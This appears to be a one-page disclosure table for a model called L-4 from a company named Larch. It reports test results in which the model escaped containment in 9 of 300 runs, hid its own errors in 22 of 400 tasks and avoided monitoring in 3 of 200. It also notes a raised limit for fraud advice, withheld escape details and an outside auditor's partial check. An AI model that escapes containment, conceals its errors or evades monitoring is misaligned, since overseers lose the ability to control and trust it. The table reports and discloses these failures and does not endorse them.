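| Decision | Released on September 20 without access to outside networks. We will restore access only after 3,000 test runs with no escapes. |
| All tests | Started 20; passed 15; failed 3; abandoned 2 after software crashes. The annex lists all 20. |
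| Failed: containment | 9 escapes in 300 runs (3%; 95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%). Limit: 0. We expect a lower rate in our next model. |
| Failed: hiding its own errors | 22 of 400 tasks. Limit: 8. |
| Failed: avoiding monitoring | 3 of 200 tasks. Limit: 0. |
| Not tested | Dangerous biology questions in languages other than English |
| Chance of a catastrophe | No estimate. We have no method that we trust. |
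| Harmful incidents | None found. We searched all 412 customer complaints and the logs for 96% of use. Customers run the other 4% without logs. |
| Exposure for investors | A customer providing 15% of revenue may cancel because of the containment result. We put the chance at 40%. |
| Advice to users | Do not connect L-4 to systems that hold patient or payment records. |
| Withheld, item 1 | How the model escaped (180 words). Reason: we have not finished the repair. No conclusion here depends on it. |
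| Withheld, item 2 | A change to training (60 words). Reason: trade secret. Our expectation of a lower escape rate depends on it. |
| Changed limits | On August 3 we raised the limit for fraud advice from 10 to 20 harmful answers per 1,000, because the old test counted some harmless answers. The result was 14, which passes the new limit and fails the old one. |
| Outside reviewer | Alder Audit. The regulator chose it, and an industry fund paid it $400,000. Larch approached no other reviewer. |
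| What Alder checked | The full annex, raw logs for 6 tests of its choice, and computing bills for unlisted tests. Larch refused its request to interview the contractor. |
| Alder's statement | "The figures on this page match the annex. We could not confirm the expected fall in escapes." Signed R. Moss, October 9, 2026 |
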